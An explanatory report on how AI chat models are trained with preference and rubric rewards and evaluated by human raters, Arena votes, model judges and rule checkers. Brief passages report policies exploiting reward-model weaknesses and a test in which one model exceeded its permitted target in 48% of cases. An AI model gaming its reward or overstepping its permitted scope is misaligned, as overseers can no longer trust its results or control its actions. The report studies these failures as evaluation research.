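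Besides the gain in creative writing, the score on Arena-Hard's difficult requests rose from 83.1 to 89.1, while the other tests the team tracked during this stage moved by at most 1.3 points. These gains deserve some caution because a language model judged both Arena-Hard tests and the team watched reward-model scores on the same prompts during training. On creative writing, the finished Rufus-Air still trailed the official version of GLM-4.5-Air, which started from the same base model and scored 60.3. This was the only reported test on which Rufus-Air did worse than that model. The team had not tried a reward model tuned for style.

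### Rubrics without preference labels

If rubrics can cover open-ended requests as well, developers might not need a preference-trained reward model at all. Weng and colleagues built a reward for such requests without human preference labels. GPT-5 reads each prompt and writes a weighted list of criteria before the policy has answered, so every answer faces the same list. Another model writes programs for any conditions that a program can check. A model judge then marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met (1, 0.5 or 0) and separately rates the whole answer out of 10. The reward combines the three results, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

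*reward = (rubric score + program score + α × overall score) / (2 + α)*

Suppose an answer meets a criterion with weight 3, partly meets one with weight 2 and misses one with weight 1. Its rubric score is (3 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 0.67. If it also passes one of two program checks and gets an overall score of 7 out of 10, the reward with α = 1 is (0.67 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.62. Under Rufus-Air's all-or-nothing rule, the failed check alone would have made the reward 0. The overall score is meant to capture qualities that no single criterion covers, such as coherence, and the researchers reduced its weight during training.

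This method raised a Qwen3.5 judge's average score on RewardBench 2 from 80.0 to 85.1, slightly above the 84.1 of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The judge's score on precise instructions rose from 61.8 to 71.0. The researchers then trained four models with the reward, and all four improved on all five tests. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, for example, went from 29.4 to 35.9 on IFBench and from 59.4 to 79.8 on a creative-writing test. These gains are relative to the starting models, so they do not show that the reward works better than preference training.

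The method still depends on strong models to write and apply the criteria, and human feedback probably helped shape those models. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) removes the stronger models too. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reads a document and writes a question based on it. It then answers the question up to 32 times, writes a rubric and grades its own answers. DPO trains the model on the best and worst answers. The model sees the document when it writes the rubric but not when it answers, so it grades with information it didn't have when answering.

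The gains were small. This training raised the creative writing score of Qwen's instruction-tuned model from 59.8 to 62.6 and its score on IFEval, another test of checkable instructions, from 70.3 to 72.3. It raised the base model's IFEval score from 31.8 to 36.7, about half of what the instruction-tuned model scored before this training. That gap shows that a small model grading itself is far from a substitute for Qwen's usual training, but it doesn't measure what human feedback adds, because the usual training includes much more than human preferences.

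### Where developers still use human preferences

DeepSeek has moved furthest from the original method. *DeepSeek-V4* describes dropping reward models that output a single score for tasks that a program cannot check. Instead, the model being trained grades answers against rubrics, and is also trained with reinforcement learning to grade better. DeepSeek used only a "minimal set" of human annotations. Xiaomi also had a language model score helpfulness and safety against detailed rubrics.

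NVIDIA has kept more of the original method. Its reward models still learn from human comparisons, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists HelpSteer3 and votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, among the data for its RLHF stage. The reward models now write out their reasoning, which *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) says makes them generalize better and lowers the risk of reward hacking.

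Even reasoning judges did not solve over-optimization. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, as policies grew, they became better at exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one. NVIDIA therefore built a new judge from the same large model as the policy and trained it on more data. The judge can also follow written principles, so the team could correct a weakness in the chat specialist by changing the principles instead of retraining the judge.

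NVIDIA also used preferences outside chat, when it trained a specialist in instruction following and factual accuracy. The training relied mostly on checkable rewards, and NVIDIA mixed in RLHF data to keep the model from overfitting to those checks and to preserve the general quality of its answers. A policy can over-optimize a checkable reward such as a word counter, just as it can a reward model, which is the more common worry. A preference score helps because it penalizes some of the bad writing that a word counter doesn't measure.

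*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) described an "alignment teacher" trained mainly with RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. A judge compared each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4, and scored it on several criteria. The average score was the reward, so this stage combined human preferences with rubrics. The alignment teacher supplied the signal for 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second. The second round was aimed partly at chat quality, because it had improved more slowly than reasoning and tool use.

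NVIDIA still pays for new comparisons, which suggests that they add something its rubrics and programs do not, but an experiment that trained the same model with and without them would be stronger evidence than a company's spending. Skywork-Reward-V2, the source of Rufus-Air's reward, also offers better evidence, because human filtering of its first round of data helped far more than filtering by language models alone. Rufus-Air's RLHF stage needed no new labels because other people had already done this work for Skywork-Reward-V2.

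## How human raters measure helpfulness and intent-following

OpenAI used human preferences to test InstructGPT as well as to train it. The main result was each model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred its answer.

### OpenAI's test

The test set had 3,196 prompts from roughly 1,800 customers, none of whose prompts appeared in the training data. Half the prompts were no longer than 49 tokens.

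Labelers compared each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. A shared baseline lets researchers rank many models without comparing every pair. Ouyang and colleagues chose the SFT model because its quality was near the middle of the range. All the good models would have beaten a much weaker baseline almost every time, which would have made them hard to tell apart.

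Labelers also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, as they did for the training data. They judged whether the answer "fails to follow the correct instruction / task" and, separately, whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs. A three-paragraph story on the right subject would follow the task but break that limit. They also judged whether the answer made up facts, would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, or gave harmful advice.

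Because a win rate only shows which answer people prefer, the quality score is useful for judging whether either answer is good. The yes-or-no questions help explain why an answer won or lost.

### What the labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). When GPT-3 received a few-shot prompt designed to make it follow instructions, the figure fell to 71% (±4 points). Two researchers each spent an hour looking for such a prompt, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score. Labelers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without that prompt.

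In their yes-or-no answers, labelers judged that InstructGPT attempted the correct task, met explicit constraints and was suitable as a customer assistant more often than GPT-3. In closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a supplied article, the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Labelers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers to these tasks and 41% of GPT-3's.

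The improvement is large, but an assistant that adds something false to one in five summaries still needs close checking. The researchers had too little data to break the yes-or-no results down reliably by model size, so they pooled all three sizes. The comparison with GPT-3 also combines the effects of demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Sexual content, harmful advice and similar problems were too rare to show significant differences between models.

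The labelers who judged the models had also produced the training data, which could have favored InstructGPT if it had learned their personal tastes. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison with a second group of labelers who had produced no training data. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. However, they came from the same vendors, so they may have shared many of the first group's tastes.

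Second, customers had written the test prompts to use with earlier InstructGPT models. Most were plain instructions, which GPT-3 handled poorly. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these were unfinished documents, such as a passage followed by "I summarized the above as:". The results changed little, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is better evidence for InstructGPT than the 85% figure because GPT-3 received the kind of prompt its users had learned to write for it.

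### From win rates to Elo scores

A win rate describes only one pair of models. To put many models on a single scale, researchers often use Elo scores, which come from chess. If one model's score is *d* points higher than another's, its expected win rate is:

*win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

Solving for *d* converts a win rate into a difference in points:

*d = 400 × log₁₀ [win rate / (1 − win rate)]*

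A win rate of 85% corresponds to an Elo difference of 400 × log₁₀(0.85 / 0.15), or about 300 points. Two models that each win half the time differ by 0 points. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, and Bai and colleagues calculate that one point of reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

| InstructGPT (175B) compared with | Win rate | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
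| GPT-3 | 85% | 301 |
| GPT-3 with few-shot prompt | 71% | 156 |
| SFT model | 73.4% | 176 |

The few-shot prompt took only an hour to find, yet it closed nearly half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT on this scale. This supports OpenAI's view that much of the training brought out abilities GPT-3 already had.

The differences are imprecise. A margin of 3 percentage points around 85% translates to between about 263 and 346 Elo points. The table also implies that prompted GPT-3 was 20 points better than the SFT model, but labelers ranked the SFT model higher when they compared models with that baseline. The margins of error are wide enough to explain this conflict, but it could also mean that no single scale fits these preferences perfectly.

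### Anthropic's live chats and hired writers

Anthropic calculated Elo scores from live conversations in which a crowdworker chatted with two models at once. At every turn, each model wrote one answer, and the worker chose the one they preferred. Because the workers wrote the requests themselves, they could test an answer with a follow-up question. But every conversation was different, so the comparisons did not use a fixed set of prompts.

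Elo scores also depend on when and how researchers collect the judgments. The gaps between Anthropic's early models were smaller in this project than in a similar earlier test. Bai and colleagues mainly suspect a change in how they sampled answers, but also suggest that the crowdworkers had changed, or had come to expect more after weeks of talking to better models. Scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, even for similar models.

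To compare their models with people, the researchers hired Upwork writers with good reviews and successful past work to write conversations between a person and a nearly ideal assistant. The researchers removed the assistant's last answer from each conversation and had their models write 17 replacements. They kept the one their reward model ranked in the middle, which excluded lucky and disastrous answers. Crowdworkers then compared the models' answers with the writers'.

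The crowdworkers preferred the responses of Anthropic's helpful and harmless model to the writers' responses about 57% of the time according to the paper's summary, or 56% according to its detailed account. Either figure gives the model a lead of only 40 to 50 Elo points. A model trained only to be helpful won 51% of the time. These results did not match the two models' scores from ordinary conversations, probably because the writers' prompts were unlike the crowdworkers' usual ones.

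The researchers advise caution about the result. They thought many of the prompts were "softball questions" and doubted that asking an assistant such questions would have much practical value. They expected a skilled human assistant to be considerably more useful than their models.

Their examples also raise doubts about whether raters notice errors. When asked to correct a short text, the model did so but then described spelling mistakes that weren't in the original. When asked about the origin of the word "gaol", it made small errors that the researchers thought most readers would miss without a reference book. A preference for such an answer shows only that it reads well, since the rater may not have noticed the errors.

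### What labelers could not know

OpenAI's labelers had to infer what the user wanted from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this inference could differ from what the user actually wanted. In one example from the labeling instructions, a customer pastes in an email and asks for a polite reply, and the answer should not invent a detail such as "I can't make it this time". A labeler can apply that rule, but only the customer knows whether the reply should accept or decline.

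The size of this gap is unknown without the customers' own judgments, but related research suggests it can be large. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people said they had meant to express in their posts with the emotions other readers labeled in the same posts. Agreement ranged from no better than chance to 0.45, where 1 is perfect. Even readers from the writer's own social group found only about 29% of the emotions the writers reported. This is only a loose comparison, because emotions are probably harder to recognize than the purpose of most requests.

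Programming requests are closer to what InstructGPT's labelers judged. In *SWE-chat* (2026), two researchers sorted real users' prompts to coding agents by intent. They refined their categories until they agreed on ten examples, then agreed on 68 of the next 90, or about three quarters. Even when they agreed, both could have been wrong about what the user wanted.

Most comparisons also had only one judgment, so a win rate is ambiguous. An 85% win rate could mean that every labeler would prefer InstructGPT's answer on the same 85% of prompts. It could also mean that on every prompt, 15% of labelers would prefer GPT-3's. In the first case, InstructGPT has weaknesses that developers can look for and fix. In the second, either answer would leave some people less satisfied than the other would.

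Researchers need several judgments of the same answer to tell these cases apart. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled every turn of a set of conversations. All five agreed on only about 25% of turns, and average agreement between pairs of raters was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance.

### A different standard for the final test

Labelers put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They could still prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless answer if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

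This change could raise or lower the win rates. The stricter standard would count against InstructGPT when it helped with a harmful request and against GPT-3 when it made up facts. Raters probably did not have to choose between the criteria on most prompts, since harmful content was rare.

Questions with false premises are one case where InstructGPT clearly had not learned the standards. The final instructions say a good answer should correct the premise. But when InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories and attributed some of them to unnamed experts. Ouyang and colleagues blame this on a shortage of such questions in the training data.

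### How confident wording hides mistakes

Raters can also understand a request and still misjudge the answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well crowdworkers notice errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5. Another looked for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests.

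The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer had the largest effect. Getting facts wrong and misstating information from the request had much smaller effects, so an answer could be wrong and still get a good score.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found an error.

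| Style of answer | False statements: crowdworkers | Researchers | Misstated request: crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest false statements in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Anyone who relied on the crowdworkers' labels would have wrongly concluded that telling a model to sound authoritative made it more accurate.

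The researchers checked only 300 examples for each kind of error and acknowledge that their judgments may be biased, so their own labels are an imperfect standard. Part of the difference in real errors arose because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these problems to fully explain.

Crowdworkers also gave higher quality scores to answers that other raters considered more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness could be raising the scores, or good answers may sound more confident because they are good. If raters reward confidence for its own sake, training on their judgments can teach a model to sound sure when it is wrong.

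The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but little time to do so. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

Crowdworkers also seem to have found more faults in an answer once they had decided it was bad. As a test of attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more false statements in them, even though the wrong prompt does not make a statement less true.

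These findings cast some doubt on OpenAI's figures of 21% and 41% for invented facts. Labelers could check closed-domain answers against the supplied text, but Hosking's crowdworkers missed most errors of that kind too. OpenAI's labelers probably did better because they had more training and closer supervision. If they still missed some invented facts, both figures are too low, and the true difference between the models could be larger or smaller than reported, depending on which model's errors were easier to miss.

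The order of questions can also affect ratings. In Hosking's study, people who had just checked an answer for particular errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with those errors. OpenAI's labelers answered the yes-or-no questions before ranking the answers. This may have made them more careful, but it probably also led them to give extra weight to the qualities OpenAI asked about.

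### Experts as raters

Specialists may notice problems that other raters miss. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares experts with crowdworkers as judges of supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations where experts considered a reply dismissive of someone's feelings, at least one crowdworker saw it as validating or understanding. A single dissenting crowdworker is enough to count toward that figure, but in a study that collects one judgment per answer, that person's judgment could be the only one recorded.

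OpenAI told its labelers to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. This was sensible in 2022, but the results therefore provide less evidence about specialized work. Such work is now a large part of what developers want to measure, and some evaluations use professionals in the relevant field.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task would take an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

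Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested. Experts judged its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, so it is not comparable with InstructGPT's win rates, and it is also out of date. In *GDPVAL*, a guide to the test, Arora (2025) discusses a figure of 70.9% that models had reached by December 2025. OpenAI published no result on this test for GPT-6 Astra, its main new model of 2026, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

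The experts also explained their choices, which gives a more useful account of intent-following than a win rate does. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost to the human professional because they failed to follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a document and did not deliver it, or ignored the reference files. GPT-5 had the fewest instruction-following failures and lost mainly because of poor formatting.

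Although the experts had more knowledge and time, they agreed with one another about as often (71%) as InstructGPT's labelers did (72.6%). The tasks were so different that the similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between raters comes from differences in what they value, such as accuracy or presentation, and not just from carelessness or ignorance.

The experts still judged work on tasks that other professionals had written, rather than on their own requests. The tasks came with full background information, which real requests often lack. The experts may also have recognized some of the models from cues such as the many em dashes in OpenAI's responses and Grok's occasional mentions of its own name.

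Cost is the main obstacle to using experts more widely. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model. At an hour each, that is nearly 2,000 hours of professional work per model, though ranking several pieces of work together would reduce the total. Other researchers have used cheaper judges on these tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a language model, which agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons.

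### People who judge answers to their own requests

When the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, no one has to guess what someone else meant, but each prompt has only one judge. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* explains that the Community Alignment dataset includes both people's own prompts, which covered a more realistic range of uses, and prompts prepared in advance, which let the researchers see how far people differed over the same request.

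People are also inconsistent about which answers they themselves want. The ten people who judged answers twice for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were choosing what they would like to receive, but they preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of all comparisons. Some of the noise in preference tests would therefore remain even if users rated the answers themselves.

A compromise is to tell raters more about the user. In an experiment in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people read a description of a programmer and judged which of two answers would suit that person better. They considered qualities such as tone, clarity and fit with the programmer's way of working, and were told not to judge correctness. This separates usefulness to a particular person from accuracy, which someone else can check. But the raters know only what the description includes.

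Raters who compare finished answers also learn little about whether a model respected limits on how to do a task. This matters more now that models browse websites and run programs for their users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when tested without the safeguards in its released version, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The test needs no preference judgments, but it measures only whether a model obeys a stated limit, not whether the user got what they wanted.

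## Public voting, model judges and automatic tests

Paying people to compare answers is slow and expensive, so developers also use public votes, judgments from other language models, and programs that check whether an answer follows the instructions.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena is a free website for comparing language models. It began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. Its operators later renamed it LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. By late June 2026, they counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

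A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models, labeled only A and B. The visitor votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. Voters judge answers to their own requests, but *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that people choose whether to use the site and whether to vote. The voters may therefore not be typical users.

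Arena fits its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind most reward models, but scores models instead of answers. A regression finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, and Arena converts them to a scale like Elo. Popular models appear in far more battles than others, so Arena gives less weight to battles between frequent pairs. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it also filters out repeated prompts (about 10% of votes), prompts meant to reveal a model's identity, such as "What is your name?" (under 4%), and people whose votes look arbitrary.

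Giving each model one score is a strong simplifying assumption. The overall rating of a model that codes well but writes dull poems depends on how many visitors ask for code. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that Arena's founding paper did not test the assumption, and cites later work in which the votes violated it. Arena partly addresses the problem with separate rankings for coding, difficult prompts and various occupations.

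### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may prefer a long, neatly formatted answer to a better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, describes a correction. For each battle, the regression also receives the relative difference in length:

*length difference = (length A − length B) / (length A + length B)*

A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The researchers calculated similar differences for headings, lists and bold text, and put all four differences on a common scale. The regression then estimates both the models' scores and how much each feature helps an answer win.

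Length had a coefficient of 0.249, lists 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while the same advantage in bold text raises it to 50.5%.

With these adjustments, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. However, LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality can have a common cause, such as a step-by-step explanation. An adjusted ranking that treats all extra length as style may therefore underrate a model whose answers are long for good reason.

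Arena's researchers have since added more corrections. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. These voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a regression term for each bias.

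### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Adjusting for style cannot correct for companies' choices about which models to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena's practices favored a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena.

Their main complaint was that a company could privately test many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, see their ratings and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

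Each measured rating is partly luck, so the highest of many ratings is probably too high. If a company enters 27 identical models and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points above the models' true level on average.

To test this on the real site, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct but does not answer the complaint, because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from this noise.

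The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulation, with a benefit of about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It put the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Between otherwise equal models, an 11-point advantage gives a 51.6% win rate and a 100-point advantage gives 64%.

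LMArena's estimate is more plausible as an estimate of the effect of luck alone, but new votes do not remove the advantage of choosing the version that Arena's voters like best. When Cohere entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena sees helping companies find their best model as a benefit of its site, but this is good for other users only if they want what Arena's voters want.

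The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in Arena's public voting was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement from Arena quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and added the publicly available version to the site.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models combined received 29.7%. They found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without telling the companies that made them. If retired models were never compared with newer ones, even indirectly through shared opponents, the votes cannot place both groups on one scale.

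"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended publishing every tested version's score and limiting each company to about three versions at a time. LMArena answered that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. Willison criticized LMArena's first replies for avoiding the question of selective publication.

Arena has since changed some of its rules and now keeps a public list of retired models. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. If a company then releases a tested model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for lucky scores, but the public still cannot see how many other versions the company tried or how they did.

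### False claims and rising standards

Voters often cannot tell whether an answer is true. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Software extracts checkable claims from both answers in a sample of battles, and AI agents search the web to estimate the probability that each claim is true. If only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer ties if its claims are mostly true and loses if they are mostly false.

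Arena found only a weak correlation between models' accuracy and their popularity. As accuracy received more weight, scores for OpenAI's and xAI's models stayed the same or rose, while scores for Anthropic's and Google's stayed the same or fell. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text battles were true. The search agents make mistakes too, but they are better able to catch an invented date than a voter who reads two answers and picks one.

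Votes are also stronger evidence of which answer is better than of whether either is good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

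Harder prompts did not explain the rise, which also appeared among repeat voters, although the researchers could identify them only by network address. But in 2024, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Rankings from different months are therefore easier to compare than absolute ratings, such as the 1-to-7 scores that OpenAI's labelers gave. The researchers suggest having people judge some unchanged models in every period to measure and subtract the change in standards.

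### Language models as judges

AlpacaEval replaces the voter with a language model. The tested model answers a fixed set of prompts, the judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, and the score is the tested model's win rate. Arena-Hard does the same with difficult prompts from Arena's users. Its original version had 500 prompts, and its second version scores creative writing separately. WildBench uses requests from real chatbot conversations and gives the judge a checklist for each one, to check the answer against what that user needed.

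These win rates depend heavily on the prompts and the baseline. The ranking-based training method of Wang and colleagues raised scores on both tests, to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 but only 11.2% on the second version of Arena-Hard. The second score is lower because that test is harder to win, not because the training failed on difficult requests.

Research cited in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that strong model judges agree with people nearly as often as people agree with one another. They also rank models much as Arena's voters do, with Singh and colleagues reporting a correlation of 98.6% between Arena-Hard and Arena. However, ranking models is easier than judging one answer, because random errors average out over hundreds of prompts. A preference that judges and voters share, such as one for confident prose, would not lower the correlation.

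*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) found no correlation between judges' preferences and direct measures of instruction following, knowledge and safety. The judges gave more weight to style than to facts or safety. A separate study, *Style Over Substance* (2025), found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Judges also tend to favor answers in a particular position. Developers can reduce this bias by asking twice, reversing the order the second time, and counting a tie if the verdict changes. A judge's preference for its own writing, such as GPT-4's preference for GPT-4 answers, is harder to remove because it applies in either order. Using judges from several companies helps only if their preferences differ.

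AlpacaEval's best-known problem was that its judge preferred longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the difference in length and other features, then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate.

Suppose the regression gives a model an advantage of 0.6 for its longer answers and 0.4 for everything else. Its predicted win rate is σ(1.0), or 73%, and removing the length advantage lowers it to σ(0.4), or 60%. This correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 and made scores harder to inflate by asking a model to write more.

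Developers can still train for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena rightly objected that Arena-Hard uses no human votes, so the experiment does not measure how much the model would have gained on Arena. It is still good evidence that a high Arena-Hard score can reflect familiarity with the kind of prompt in the test.

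Since July 2026, Arena has used a reward model called AutoEval to score new releases before enough people have voted on them. AutoEval was trained on millions of votes, and Arena says it predicts voters' choices 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Its rankings of models released after its training had a correlation above 0.98 with the later human results. But a reward model trained to predict votes will also reproduce the voters' mistakes.

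### Running an answer through a checker

IFEval avoids judges by using only instructions that a program can check. It has 25 types, including word limits, required keywords and bans on commas. Suppose a prompt asks for a recall notice for a kettle, in two paragraphs and fewer than 60 words, using "refund" at least twice and no commas. A model answers:

> We are recalling the K2 kettle because its handle can come loose. Please stop using it today.
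>
> Return the kettle to any store for a full refund. You do not need a receipt, and refunds take five days.

The program runs one check for each condition:

| Condition | Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paragraphs | Split at blank lines and count | 2 | Pass |
| Fewer than 60 words | Count words | 38 | Pass |
| "Refund" at least twice | Search for the letters | 2 | Pass |
| No commas | Search for commas | 1 | Fail |

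The answer meets 75% of the conditions but scores 0 on the stricter measure that most developers report, which requires it to meet all of them. Replacing the comma with a period would raise that score to 1.

Even these simple checks involve some interpretation. The search counted "refund" inside "refunds", but a program that matched only whole words would have counted it once and failed the answer. A notice that told customers to keep using the kettle could also pass every check.

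### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

A model can do well on IFEval by being trained on its 25 types of instruction. IFBench tests for this with 58 new types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, which introduced IFBench, reports that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar constraints and did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

MultiChallenge tests whether a model can keep track of a conversation. The model may have to keep following an instruction from many turns earlier, remember a detail the user mentioned in passing, or revise the right version of a document. A program cannot check all of this, so a model judge answers a specific question about each final reply.

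Chang and colleagues published these scores in September 2026. They tested the first four models themselves and took the other two models' scores from public sources, so comparisons between the two groups are less reliable.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | MultiChallenge | Arena-Hard: difficult requests | Arena-Hard: creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | 95.4 | 76.9 | 65.8 | 89.1 | 53.0 |
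| Nemotron 3 Super | 91.3 | 68.6 | 50.7 | 74.5 | 61.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 83.0 | 33.6 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 60.3 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 79.5 | 29.3 | 36.5 | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (122B) | 93.4 | 76.1 | 61.5 | 75.2 | – |
| GPT-OSS (117B) | 88.9 | 69.0 | 45.3 | 90.3 | – |

Every model did worse on IFBench than on IFEval, by between 17 and 50 points. Harder constraints alone could explain a drop, but they don't as easily explain why its size varies so much. Nemotron 3 Super leads GLM-4.5-Air by 8 points on IFEval and by 35 on IFBench. This suggests that a good IFEval score can come partly from practice with its types of instruction, though scores near 100 also limit how far a strong model can lead.

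Training data may also come to include the kinds of constraint that IFBench tests. Chang and colleagues compared their supervised training data with the tests and removed 130 examples that overlapped with IFBench and 21 that overlapped with IFEval. Removing close copies can still leave other examples that teach the same kinds of constraint.

Real conversations are harder to prepare for. Since June 2026, Arena has also rated AI agents on what happens while people work with them. Its steerability measure originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit and each mistake gave a model another chance to score. In September, Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it could judge.

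### When the tests disagree

GLM-4.5-Air's results varied considerably between tests. It met all the conditions in 83% of IFEval's prompts but only about a third of IFBench's. It scored 7 points higher than Rufus-Air in creative writing but 43 points lower on IFBench.

These results are compatible because each test measures a different part of what a user wants. IFEval and IFBench measure how well a model follows explicit rules, and IFBench better indicates how it will handle rules it has rarely seen. MultiChallenge also tests whether the model takes account of the user's earlier requests and circumstances. In creative writing, Arena-Hard mostly measures how well an answer meets unstated wishes, such as for a story worth reading, as inferred by another language model. Only Arena's voters know what they meant to ask for, but they vote for the answer they like on first reading, before they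 have tried to use it.

Rufus-Air is therefore probably the better choice for someone who needs product listings in a strict format, while a novelist might try GLM-4.5-Air first. Averaging the five scores would hide this difference.

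## Benchmark regressions and how they are reduced

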